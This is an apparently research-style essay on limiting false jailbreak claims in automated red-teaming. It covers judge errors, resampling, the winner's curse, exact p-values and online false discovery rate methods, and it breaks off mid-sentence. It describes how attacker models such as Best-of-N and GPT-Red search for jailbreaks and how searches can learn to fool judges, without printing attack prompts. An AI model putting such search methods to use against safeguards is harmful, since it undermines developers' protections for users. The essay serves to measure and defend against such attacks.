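# Controlling the share of false jailbreak claims in automated red-teaming: online false discovery rate methods and attacks that share a template

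## What automated red-teaming reports, and what a false claim is

Automated red-teaming uses software, usually another language model, to search for inputs that make an AI model misbehave, so that its developer can fix the weakness before anyone exploits it. One such input is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. The search produces a list of prompts that each appeared to work, but some of these claims are false. The model may refuse when someone sends the prompt again, or a closer reading of the first response may find nothing harmful in it. Statisticians have a well-developed theory for limiting the share of false entries in a long list of claims, including claims that arrive one at a time. Applying it to jailbreaks requires some adaptation because little research has combined the two fields.

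### The red-teaming loop

*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. An attacker model proposes a prompt, the target model responds, and a judge model scores how far the response exhibits the forbidden behavior. The attacker learns from the score and tries again, and the search keeps each prompt that the judge counts as a success. A prompt that has succeeded at least once, and that nobody has re-tested, is a candidate.

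The target is a model together with its settings. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) includes the system prompt, the sampling temperature and the decoding scheme among these settings. A prompt that works under one configuration may fail under another. The paper also separates the judge, which returns 1 or 0 for each response, from the "oracle" criterion it stands in for, which is roughly what an expert would rule after reading the response against the developer's policy. A red team wants to know whether a response meets the oracle criterion, but it observes only the judge's output. According to *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), the judge is nearly always automated and rarely checked.

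The last step of the loop is often lenient. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) points out that standard evaluations count an attack as successful if the judge flags any one of the sampled responses.

Some systems apply a stricter test and generate too many prompts for people to read them all. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) counts a prompt as a success only if it draws harmful responses in five attempts out of five. In the basic version of the method, those responses come from a small substitute model, because querying the intended target that often is frequently infeasible. The method allows 10,000 generated prompts for each pairing of a safety policy with a language. Its 14 policies and 8 languages make 112 pairings, so a full evaluation of one target can use more than 1.1 million prompts. A pairing counts as covered once the system finds over 1,000 distinct successes,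 so if every pairing were covered, the developer would have a list of more than 112,000 successful prompts.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red, an automated attacker, with roughly as much compute as its recent large post-training runs (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). Most of GPT-Red's work concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the target reads, but its training tasks also include jailbreaks. In a replicated public challenge, it found working attacks in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, according to the company's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026). During training, the attacker may query the target many times while it refines an attack, but the system discards those intermediate calls and re-checks the final attack on a new run, scoring a single fresh response.

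### False claims and the rates that count them

Language models sample their responses, so the same prompt can draw a refusal on one attempt and compliance on the next. The quantity of interest is therefore the prompt's success rate θ, the probability that it draws a harmful response from the target on a fresh attempt. A tester fixes a threshold θ0 in advance, and a reported jailbreak is a false claim if its θ is at or below θ0. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) addresses the closely related question of whether a model, given a prompt and a decoding strategy, can generate a jailbreak response with likelihood above a specified threshold.

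If the threshold θ0 is 10%, reporting a prompt that works one time in fifty counts as a false claim, yet an adversary who sends that prompt a hundred times has an 87% chance of getting through at least once. A developer who worries about patient adversaries should set θ0 much lower, though telling two very low rates apart takes a great many responses. Either threshold is defensible if the tester chooses it before seeing the results.

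For the t-th candidate, the null hypothesis H_t is that θ is at or below θ0. The tester draws fresh responses and uses them to compute a p-value P_t, which tends to be small only when H_t is false. In their review *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022) require that, if H_t is true, Pr(P_t ≤ x) ≤ x for every x between 0 and 1. If θ0 = 0.1 and a candidate succeeds in all three fresh attempts, the probability of that result under the null hypothesis is at most 0.1³ = 0.001, which is the p-value. A tester who reports every candidate with a p-value of at most 0.05 has at most a 5% chance of wrongly reporting any given candidate whose null hypothesis is true.

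That promise covers one candidate at a time. For a whole list, let R(T) be the number of claims after T candidates and V(T) the number of those that are false. Three quantities then describe the errors:

- False discovery proportion: FDP(T) = V(T) / max(R(T), 1)
- False discovery rate: FDR(T) = the expected value of FDP(T)
- Family-wise error rate: FWER(T) = Pr(V(T) ≥ 1), the probability of any false claim at all

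The false discovery proportion describes one actual list of claims, and it can't be computed because the number of false claims, V(T), is unknown. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the average of that proportion over hypothetical repetitions of the whole campaign. An FDR of 5% could mean that nine campaigns in ten report no false claims and the tenth reports a list that is half false. The FDR never exceeds the family-wise error rate, and the two are equal when no candidate is a real jailbreak, since every claim is then false.

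Which rate to control depends on how much harm a false report would do. If a single one would do serious damage, say in a public accusation against another company's model, the family-wise rate is the natural choice. But controlling it requires a very strict threshold on long lists. The simplest way to hold it at 5% over 1,000 candidates is to require a p-value of at most 0.00005 for each, and many real jailbreaks will not meet that threshold unless the tester collects far more responses. When a safety team hands findings to engineers, false ones mostly waste time, and the team can tolerate five wasted investigations in a hundred but not fifty. The false discovery rate seems the better fit for that use.

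### How a 5% test gives a list that is mostly wrong

Suppose an attacker hands over 1,000 candidates, of which 50 are real jailbreaks. The tester re-checks each one at level 0.05, with a test that detects 80% of real jailbreaks (80% power). This passes 40 of the 50 real jailbreaks and up to 5% of the 950 null candidates, about 47. More than half of the roughly 87 reports are therefore false, even though every test worked as specified. The engineer who receives the list cares about the share of reports that are false, which the 5% level does not limit.

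The numbers are an illustration, and the result depends heavily on how many candidates are real to begin with:

| Real candidates among 1,000 | True reports | False reports | False share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 25 | 6% |
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 20% |
| 50 | 40 | 47.5 | 54% |
| 10 | 8 | 49.5 | 86% |

These are worst cases in one respect, because a prompt whose success rate is well below θ0 passes less than 5% of the time. A stricter level of 0.01 would also reduce the false reports in the third row to 9.5, provided the tester draws enough extra responses to keep the power at 80%.

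A base rate near 5% is plausible. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with 1,836 altered versions of benchmark prompts. Automated classifiers flagged 312 cases where a model seemed to switch from refusing to complying. Human checkers confirmed 19 of them (6.1%), so a list of all the flagged cases would have been about 94% wrong by their standard. These figures match the example only loosely, because the checkers also rejected prompts whose alteration had changed the original intent, and they judged existing candidates but may not have measured a success rate on fresh responses.

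The same arithmetic applies one step earlier, at the judge. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, began with a red-teaming tool that had reported many successes, most of which turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase back. They model a crude pattern-matching judge that catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 30% of harmless responses. If 5% of 1,000 attempts truly succeed, the judge flags 330, of which 45 are genuine, so roughly six reports in seven are spurious. These error rates are assumed, and a better judge would produce a smaller share of spurious reports. But a judge's precision on a benchmark doesn't reliably predict its precision in a campaign, because precision falls as real successes become rarer, even if the judge stays the same.

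Successful attacks may be getting rarer, which, other things equal, raises the share of reported successes that are false. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol model fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. A program can check success on many of those tasks, so false claims are less of a problem there. But if a jailbreak search had the same success rate and its judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless responses, it would produce about twenty false flags for every genuine one.

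### Benjamini–Hochberg and a stream without an end

The standard remedy dates from 1995, when the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a procedure for holding the false discovery rate at a chosen limit q. Given m p-values, it runs as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, p(1) ≤ p(2) ≤ … ≤ p(m).
2. Find the largest k for which p(k) ≤ kq/m.
3. Report the candidates with the k smallest p-values, or none if no such k exists.

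If the p-values are valid and independent, the FDR is at most q. This is proven to hold however many of the candidates are real. The threshold adapts to the evidence. In the example above, with q = 0.05 and about 40 strong candidates, it is about 40 × 0.05/1,000 = 0.002. About two of the 950 null candidates would pass, compared with 47 before. The tester needs more responses per candidate to reach p-values that small, but far fewer than the family-wise threshold of 0.00005 would require.

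An attacker that runs continuously keeps increasing m, the number of candidates, but the procedure needs every p-value at once, and each candidate's threshold depends on all the others. Robertson and colleagues note that repeating such a procedure as the list grows can change past decisions. Suppose q = 0.05 and four candidates arrive over time. The first has a p-value of 0.03. Its threshold is 0.05 because it is the only candidate, so the tester reports it. The second has a p-value of 0.6. Now m is 2, the threshold for the smallest p-value is 0.025, and the tester has to withdraw the first report. The last two have p-values of 0.001 and 0.002. The first candidate now has the third-smallest p-value of four, for which the threshold is 0.0375, so it is a discovery again, but by then an engineer may have spent a week on it or dropped it.

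Limiting the false discovery rate to 5% in each batch of candidates does not guarantee the same limit for the list pooled across batches. For example, a system might test one batch a day for 201 days, with ten real jailbreaks in the first batch, all found, and none in the other 200. On each of those 200 days, the procedure makes at least one false claim with probability up to 5%, so it could make about ten false claims in total. About half the pooled list would then be false, even though the procedure met the 5% limit in every batch.

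A continuous search needs an online procedure, which decides on each candidate as it arrives, using only that candidate's evidence and earlier decisions, without knowing how many candidates will follow. Such procedures exist and come with proofs.

### What has been tried on AI models

Of the published work on language models, *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) probably comes closest to this. In its system, one model proposes descriptions of how a modified language model behaves differently from the original. The system then tests each description on prompts that were not used to propose it, and applies Benjamini–Hochberg at q = 0.05. In one comparison, about 108 of 135 descriptions passed. Testing jailbreak candidates requires the same separation of search from test, but this system's hypotheses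 come in a fixed batch and concern general behavior.

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) addresses a similar problem, in which patterns in a model's errors look strong only because someone searched for the strongest. Its method compares real patterns with shuffled decoys, then checks the survivors on held-out examples. The method also works on a batch, and the paper states that it does not guarantee a limit on the false discovery rate. When the errors in one benchmark were shuffled so that no real pattern remained, the decoy stage still selected at least one pattern in 23.0% of runs, compared with 4.6% for Benjamini–Hochberg at the same nominal limit of 10%. The held-out check reduced those figures to 8.5% and 1.4%.

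Work on attacks tends to measure errors after the fact. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a false positive rate, which experts estimate by auditing a sample, and a reproducibility rate over independent trials. Both are useful for describing a finished list, but neither sets a threshold that would keep the false share below a chosen limit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a single result should change belief. By her formula, a reproduced failure from a procedure with false-positive probability ε multiplies by 1/ε the odds that the model can produce the output. In the example of 50 real candidates in 1,000, an ε of 0.05 multiplies the odds by twenty, from 1:19 to 20:19, which is a probability of about 51%.

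As of December 2026, no published study seems to have applied online false discovery rate control to jailbreak findings. The proofs for these methods apply to any stream of p-values that meets their conditions, but no one has tested whether the p-values from a real red-teaming campaign meet them.

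## Why candidate jailbreaks fail when they are tried again

A candidate's first success may come from randomness in the target's responses, an error by the judge, or chance in the search, since a search that tries thousands of prompts will turn up some that look much better than they are. Sending a prompt again is a good way to catch lucky successes, but it does little to catch a mistake that the judge makes every time.

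### Chance in the target's sampling

Temperature controls how much randomness enters a model's choice of each next word. At temperature 1 the model samples from its unaltered probabilities, and at temperature 0 it picks the most likely word. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) provides an early measurement of how temperature affects jailbreaks. It studies an attack that sends randomly altered versions of a request until one gets through. The researchers took prompts that had worked and sent each one 100 more times. At temperature 1, text prompts drew a harmful response only 30% of the time, image prompts 25% and audio prompts 15%. The text figure ranged from about 15% on Gemini Pro to 46% on Claude Sonnet. At temperature 0, a prompt tended to work either nearly every time or almost never.

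Those prompts had all succeeded before. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) measured attacks that nobody had selected for success. GPT-4o served as attacker, target and judge, all at temperature 1. The attacker wrote 384 attacks, and the researchers ran each one 50 times against a randomly seeded target. Most attacks had success rates near zero, and the rest were spread across higher rates. The paper calls the expected success of a single attack its "discoverability", which is the success rate θ as this judge scores it.

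When success rates vary this much, the result of a single try is often misleading. Suppose nine in ten attacks work 2% of the time and the rest work 60% of the time. About 23% of the attacks that succeed on a single try would be ones that work only 2% of the time. Even after 50 tries, the estimated success rate for an attack with a true rate of 10% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

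Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, compared single responses from Llama 3.1 8B with the verdict from many samples of the same prompt. The two agreed 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures look more reassuring than the 30% above, probably because the tests used different kinds of prompts. In a general test set, the model makes the same decision nearly every time on most prompts, whereas a search for jailbreaks selects many borderline ones.

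Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove all randomness. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, sent 20 harmless prompts to two commercial models ten times each at temperature 0. Repeated responses were identical 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found that 6.3% of 700 responses changed when they re-ran identical prompts on their own machines. When two candidate words are nearly tied, the result can depend on which other prompts the computer processes in the same batch. A change in wording does not necessarily change the verdict. The larger problem with re-checking at temperature 0 is that ten nearly identical responses carry little more information than one, and they are weak evidence of how the target will behave when users run it at temperature 1.

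Higher temperatures also change which prompts become candidates. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 decoding settings, using Llama 2 chat models. The average success rate of a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But as the temperature rose, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from a success rate of practically zero to slightly above zero. The second group matters most for false claims, because a search that keeps sampling will usually get a success from one of these requests eventually, but a re-check will usually fail.

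Sometimes a candidate fails on a second try because the target has changed. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that one attack's success rate on OpenAI's GPT models fell to about 5% after its prompts became public, probably because of safety patches. A candidate found before such a patch may have been a real jailbreak of the old target. A re-check should therefore be run soon after the search, on the same model version and with the same settings.

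### Chance in the search

An attacker that starts from a different random seed will try different prompts and may succeed on different requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this by running the same search three times on 100 harmful requests. They attacked Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak defenses, and added no safeguards. Each run gave one yes-or-no result per request.

They compared the lists with φ, the correlation coefficient for two yes-or-no variables. Let a be the number of requests that both runs broke, d the number that neither broke, and b and c the numbers that only the first or only the second broke. Then

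φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

φ is 1 when two lists are identical and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. The three pairs of runs had φ values of 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, with a mean of 0.620.

Some of that disagreement could come from the judge, which does not always give the same verdict on the same text. To measure this, Alotaibi and Ahmed had the judge score one run's responses twice. The two sets of verdicts agreed at φ = 0.926 on average, so the judge's inconsistency accounts for only a small part of the disagreement between runs, and most of it comes from the search.

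The attack succeeded on about 74% of requests. If two runs both have that success rate, φ = 0.62 means that the result differs between them on about 15 requests in 100. It would differ on about 3 at φ = 0.926 and about 38 at φ = 0. These results are for one small model and 100 requests, and the estimate is not very precise, since adding the third run lowered the mean by 0.038.

The φ values describe requests, and the attacker generates new prompts for each request in every run. If a second run fails to break a request, the first run's prompt may still work. Rerunning the attacker to reproduce a finding therefore tests the attacker rather than the original prompt. The null hypothesis H_t concerns one particular prompt, so a re-check has to send that exact prompt.

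Overall success rates seem to reproduce better than individual results. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to re-implement 30 published attacks and compared their success rates with the originals. The average difference was only +0.26 percentage points, though individual attacks ranged from 16 points below to 20 above, and the typical gap in either direction was 5.7 points. The procedure itself produced part of this agreement. When an attack fell more than 10 points short, the system reworked it once and kept the new version if it scored at least as well, but it made no such correction for attacks that scored too high. Even when two runs have the same overall success rate, they can succeed on different requests; each can break 74 requests in 100 and still disagree about 15 of them.

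### Judge error

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B without any jailbreak, 100 times each at temperature 0.8. They counted a request as a success if any of its 100 responses passed. A judge that passed any response without a refusal phrase gave a success rate of 100%. A trained classifier gave 80%, and a language model that scored how specific and convincing each response was gave 50%. One author's informal, subjective manual review put the rate at about 42%. Some responses accepted by the looser judges were incoherent text containing words from the request.

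The same researchers found an even wider gap for an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, which succeeded in 96.0% of cases by the refusal-phrase test and 2.7% by the language-model judge. In 31 of the 50 final responses they examined from one target, the model had only translated the request back into English. The classifier was not consistently stricter or looser than the language-model judge. It rejected every response to an attack that wraps requests in fiction, while the judge accepted 37%.

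These comparisons show that judges disagree, but measuring their error rates requires human labels. For *ATTCK-R* (2026), a study of attacks that unfold over a long conversation, two doctoral students in cybersecurity labeled 300 conversations. The study estimates that its judge wrongly flags about 12% of harmless cases and misses about 15% of harmful ones. It puts the resulting error in its attack success rates at about 2.5 percentage points, which seems too low in general. If the true success rate is α, the measured rate averages 0.85α + 0.12(1 − α). This is within 2.5 points of α only when α is between about 35% and 54%. When α is 5%, the measured rate is about 16%, three times the true rate.

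Every candidate jailbreak starts with a response that a judge has flagged as harmful, and judges are also probably less accurate on these responses than on ordinary ones, most of which are plain refusals. The 6,642 human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* cover responses that one automated judge had already flagged. On a balanced subset of these, other judges performed close to chance. JailJudge, for example, scored between 0.48 and 0.64 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of harmful from harmless responses. Adding more judges may not help much, since on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

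A judge's mistakes can be random or systematic, and the difference matters for re-checks. Monteuuis and colleagues measured the random part by having a judge score each attack ten times and counting a success only if all ten verdicts were "harmful". This lowered measured success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to 0, so they attribute it entirely to randomness in the judge. Under the ten-verdict rule, one attack's success rate was 32% at a judge temperature of 1 and 86% at temperature 0.

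Setting a judge's temperature to 0 makes its verdicts more consistent but not more accurate. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, 4.7% of repeated calls at temperature 0 still changed the verdict. More importantly, a consistent judge that mistakes a certain style of refusal for compliance will do so every time. Suppose a target always refuses a prompt, but the judge marks 60% of its refusals as compliance because they quote enough of the request. Sampling more responses would still give a measured success rate near 60%, when the true rate is zero. The same mistake may recur for every prompt built on the same template. A test can allow for judge error only if someone has measured the error rate on similar responses.

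A real jailbreak can also fail a re-check because the judge mislabels it or declines to score it. Alotaibi and Ahmed had one annotator label 618 responses, most of which the judge had scored inconsistently or declined to score. The annotator marked 494 as harmful, compared with 402 in the automated labels. If the annotator was correct, 85% of the automated positives were right, but they covered only 69% of the harmful responses. The judge declined to score 240 of 8,003 responses, and a second judge counted 167 of those as successes. Counting the unscored responses as failed attacks would have lowered the measured success rate by 7 to 9 points for each defense.

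Some evaluations disagree because they define success differently. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, count a jailbreak as successful only if the response is correct and usable. They collected 154 responses in which models appeared to comply but deliberately gave inaccurate answers. Five existing evaluation methods counted between 57% and 96% of these as successful jailbreaks. Their own method, which checks each step of an answer against web sources, still accepted 42%. They did not verify that each answer was wrong, so these percentages are only approximate false-positive rates. On three of four earlier benchmarks, their method rejected between 22.1% and 51.0% of the responses that the benchmark had labeled as successes.

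The human labelers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* used nearly the opposite rule. They could count a response as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would fail in practice. Both rules are reasonable, since a developer who wants the model to refuse will care about the attempt, while one who worries about weapons will care more about whether the instructions work. But the choice of rule can change whether a candidate counts as real, so the tester needs to choose both the rule and θ0 in advance.

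### Selection

Even with a perfect judge and an unchanging target, picking the best-looking prompts from a search inflates their scores. Suppose an attacker tries 200 prompts five times each, and every one has θ = 0.05. The probability that a given prompt succeeds two or more times is

1 − 0.95⁵ − 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.0226,

so about 4.5 of the 200 will do so. Each of those will have an observed success rate of at least 40%, eight times the truth.

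| Successes required in five tries | Prompts expected to qualify | Observed success rate | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 45.2 | at least 20% | 5% |
| 2 or more | 4.5 | at least 40% | 5% |
| 3 or more | 0.2 | at least 60% | 5% |

Every prompt in the search has the same 5% chance of working on each attempt. Even so, there is a 99% chance that at least one prompt will succeed twice or more, and the highest observed success rate will average about 44%. The prompts that the attacker selects were only the luckiest, and they will work 5% of the time on fresh attempts.

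The bias persists when some of the prompts are good. If we replace ten of the 200 with prompts that work half the time, and again keep those with two or more successes, about 12 will qualify, of which about four are weak. The qualifying prompts have an average observed success rate of 52%, but their average true rate is 34%. This is the winner's curse seen in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated most.

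A stricter filter during the search helps but doesn't remove the problem. When Monteuuis and colleagues required a prompt to succeed ten times in a row before the search accepted it, the share of accepted prompts that later passed ten verdicts out of ten rose by 12 to 30 percentage points. But with enough prompts, some can pass even a strict filter by luck. Among 10,000 prompts that each work half the time, about ten would be expected to succeed ten times out of ten. Only responses collected after selection, with none from the search mixed in, give an unbiased estimate of a prompt's success rate.

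Selection also multiplies judge errors. Nguyen and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and the attacker has 50 tries at each request. If the errors are independent, the attack will appear to succeed on 39.5% of requests even though every try failed. Some searches allow as many as 10,000 tries per request, enough for an error rate of one in a thousand to make a false success almost certain. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack based on heavy sampling had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for the share of flagged responses that were truly harmful.

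### What an attack success rate can support

Red teams usually summarize a campaign by its attack success rate, which all of these errors affect. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, argue that noise throughout the evaluation process can sometimes make it impossible to compare attacks fairly. Chouldechova and colleagues specify that a comparison is sound only if the two rates estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and each rate measures its quantity accurately.

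The first condition often fails because studies measure "success rate" differently. It usually means the share of requests that an attack broke, but studies allow different numbers of attempts per request. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and another 31%. For the 89% figure, a request counted as broken, at least approximately, if any of 392 responses succeeded, while the 31% figure was based on one response per request. A request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. They also sampled 50 responses to each of 160 unaltered requests from Llama 2 7B at a very high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest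 that repetition alone explains much of the apparent success of sophisticated attacks.

The second condition can fail even if both rates come from the same judge. In an example from the same paper, two targets each have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. It makes more false positives on one target and more misses on the other, so it reports 60% for the first and 46% for the second. The requests can also be flawed. One benchmark had ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities, but the researchers judged that answering would clearly break the developer's policy for only one of them.

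Evidence is mixed on whether rankings are safer than absolute numbers. Monteuuis and colleagues found that the order of attacks stayed the same when they required more consistent verdicts. Nguyen and colleagues reversed the order of two attacks by changing the budget. With one response allowed for the first attack and up to 25 for the second, the second led by 64% to 32%. With at most five for each, the first led by 66% to 16%. The findings are compatible because the first study varied the strictness of the verdict, while the second varied the number and arrangement of attempts. A ranking is probably safe to use only when the attacks had similar budgets.

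An attack success rate describes what happened in one campaign, under its own settings and judge. Chouldechova and colleagues add that red teaming can be valuable without any rate, because one clear example proves that a target is capable of a behavior. Neither the rate nor the example shows which prompts on a list will work again. If each of 100 prompts gets one try, a success rate of 10% could mean that ten of them always work and 90 never do, or that all 100 work one time in ten. If a prompt must have a success rate above θ0 = 0.1 to count as a real jailbreak, the ten successes are all real in the first case and all false claims in the second.

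## Testing one candidate on fresh responses

A tester re-checks a candidate by sending the same prompt to the target several more times and testing the null hypothesis that θ is at or below θ0. The calculations are simplest if the judge makes no mistakes, and the tester can correct for judge errors afterward.

### Choosing θ0

Rejecting the null hypothesis means concluding that the prompt's success rate is above θ0, which is a stronger claim than saying the prompt can work. If θ0 were zero, a single harmful response would be enough to reject the null, since a prompt that never works can't produce one. But a prompt that works once in 100,000 tries could pass that test.

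A developer can derive θ0 from the number of times it assumes an adversary will try a prompt. Someone who sends a prompt N times, with independent responses, succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − θ)^N. Setting this probability to one half gives θ0 = 1 − 0.5^(1/N), which is about 0.067 for ten tries, 0.007 for 100 and 0.0007 for 1,000.

Low success rates matter because repeated attempts can change which attacks are dangerous. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. With one attempt per request, an attack that randomly alters the text did worse than a trained attacker, but with 15 attempts it did better. They also modeled how success rates vary across requests and used the model to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts from 100 samples. The average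 error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. Their success rates describe requests, and the attacker may write a new prompt on each attempt, but the formula for repeated attempts is the same.

A very low θ0 makes sense only if the rare successes are real. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the extra successes from repeated sampling are harmful answers that the target usually suppresses or incoherent text that happens to pass the judge. Their manual review suggests that some are suppressed harmful answers, but they call this a hypothesis.

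### Why the search responses do not count

Counting responses from the search distorts the p-value as well as the estimated success rate. Suppose an attacker stops at a prompt's first success, and the tester then draws two fresh responses, which also succeed. If the tester counts all three and θ0 is 0.1, the p-value appears to be 0.1³ = 0.001. But the attacker chose the prompt because it had succeeded, so the first success was guaranteed. A prompt with θ = 0.1 passes the two fresh trials with probability 0.1² = 0.01, ten times the apparent p-value.

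The fresh responses must also be independent draws with the same success rate. Software security has a similar problem, since a failed exploit can leave a program in a damaged state that affects the next attempt. The exploit-verification system described in *HAVE* (2026) deals with this by restoring a saved copy of the machine before every trial. For a language model, the equivalent is a new conversation for each response, with any stored answers or memory of earlier conversations switched off.

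Fresh responses do not remove judge errors that the search has learned to exploit. Some attacks use a judge's scores to improve their prompts, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* warns that they may find ways to mislead the judge instead of the target. Re-checking with a different judge may not solve this. When all the other judges in that paper's comparison were wrong about a response, the remaining one was right as little as 17% of the time.

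### A failed retry is not a false claim

A jailbreak with θ = 0.3 is well above a threshold of 0.1, yet it fails a single retry 70% of the time. Suppose a list has 100 reports, of which 95 are real jailbreaks with θ = 0.3 and five are false claims with θ = 0.05. If an engineer tries each prompt once, about 66.5 of the real jailbreaks and 4.75 of the false claims will fail, which is 71% of the list, although only 5% of it is false.

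The same reasoning applies to any re-check. Let π be the share of reports that are false, w the re-check's power (the probability that a real jailbreak passes) and a its error rate (the probability that a false claim passes). The expected share of reports that fail is

F = π(1 − a) + (1 − π)(1 − w).

With π = 0.05, w = 0.8 and a = 0.05, F is 0.0475 + 0.19, or about 24%. Most of those failures are real jailbreaks that the re-check missed.

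Someone who knows the power and error rate can solve for the false share:

π = (F − (1 − w)) / (w − a).

With 100 reports, chance alone gives this estimate a standard error of about 6 percentage points, which is more than the 5% false share being measured. The estimate also depends heavily on w, which varies with the true success rates of the real jailbreaks. If the power is 75% but the tester believes it is 80%, a list that is 5% false will appear to be about 11% false. The failure rate on retry is therefore a poor substitute for controlling false claims when the tester first decides what to report.

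### The exact p-value and the cost of counting

Suppose the tester decides in advance to draw n fresh responses, and k of them succeed. The p-value is the probability of k or more successes when θ is exactly θ0:

p = Σ C(n, j) θ0^j (1 − θ0)^(n − j), summed over j from k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j responses out of n. Lower values of θ make k or more successes less likely, so the p-value is valid for every θ at or below θ0. With θ0 = 0.1 and eight responses, the possible values are:

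| Successes in eight | p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.038 |
| 4 | 0.00502 |
| 5 | 0.00043 |
| 6 | 0.000023 |

The gaps between these values make the test conservative. If the test level is 0.005, four successes give a p-value just above it, so the tester must require five. A null candidate then has at most a 0.00043 probability of passing, less than a tenth of the test level.

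Drawing fewer responses can make a real jailbreak more likely to pass the test. With seven responses, four successes give a p-value of 0.0027, which is below the 0.005 level. A jailbreak with θ = 0.5 passes this test 50% of the time, compared with 36% with eight responses. The tester should therefore choose n to suit the test level before seeing any results.

Requiring every response to succeed, as Monteuuis and colleagues propose, loses far more power. A prompt that works 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of succeeding ten times out of ten. This standard suits a search for highly reliable attacks. For testing whether θ exceeds 0.1, a rule of at least five successes in ten has an error rate of 0.16% and passes 62% of prompts with θ = 0.5.

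Mid-p-values and randomized p-values can also recover the lost power. A mid-p-value counts only half the probability of the observed result, which lowers the p-value for three successes in eight from 0.038 to 0.022. But this can push the error rate above the test level. At a level of 0.03, the tester would report candidates with three successes, a number that null candidates reach up to 3.8% of the time. A randomized p-value counts a random fraction of the observed result's probability instead of half. When θ = θ0, its error rate is exactly the test level, but two testers with identical responses can reach different decisions, which is a drawback for a method meant to make findings reproducible.

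Döhler, Meah and Roquain (2021), in *Online multiple testing with super-uniformity reward*, keep the ordinary p-value and put the unused error allowance toward later tests. Let F_t(x) be the largest probability that a null candidate's p-value is at most x. A test at level α_t leaves α_t − F_t(α_t) unused. In the example with eight responses and a level of 0.005, this is 0.005 − 0.00043 = 0.00457, nearly all of the level. Their procedures spread this amount over later candidates, raising their test levels.

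They prove that this preserves control of the family-wise error rate or of the marginal false discovery rate, which is the expected number of false claims divided by the expected number of claims. The result for the marginal rate requires null p-values to be independent of earlier decisions, or to meet a slightly weaker condition. They do not prove control of the ordinary false discovery rate. Power rose substantially on simulated data and on a large set of mouse genetics experiments, and the gain would probably be large for re-checks too, since these use few responses.

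### Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear

Fixing the number of responses in advance can waste responses. If a candidate fails its first six tries, the last two will rarely change the decision, and if it succeeds five times in a row, the tester already has strong evidence. But if the tester computes an ordinary p-value after each response and stops at the first one below 0.05, the error rate can exceed 5%. For a prompt with θ = θ0 = 0.1, the probability of a false report reaches 9% within 20 responses. It approaches 100% if the tester continues indefinitely, because every new response is another chance for the p-value to fall below 0.05. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking for a significant result before deciding whether to collect more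 data.

An e-value allows this kind of checking. The tester picks an alternative success rate θ1 above θ0 and compares how well the two rates explain each response. Starting from 1, the e-value is multiplied by θ1/θ0 after each success and by (1 − θ1)/(1 − θ0) after each failure. With θ1 = 0.5 and θ0 = 0.1, these factors are 5 and 5/9. After five successes in eight responses, the e-value is

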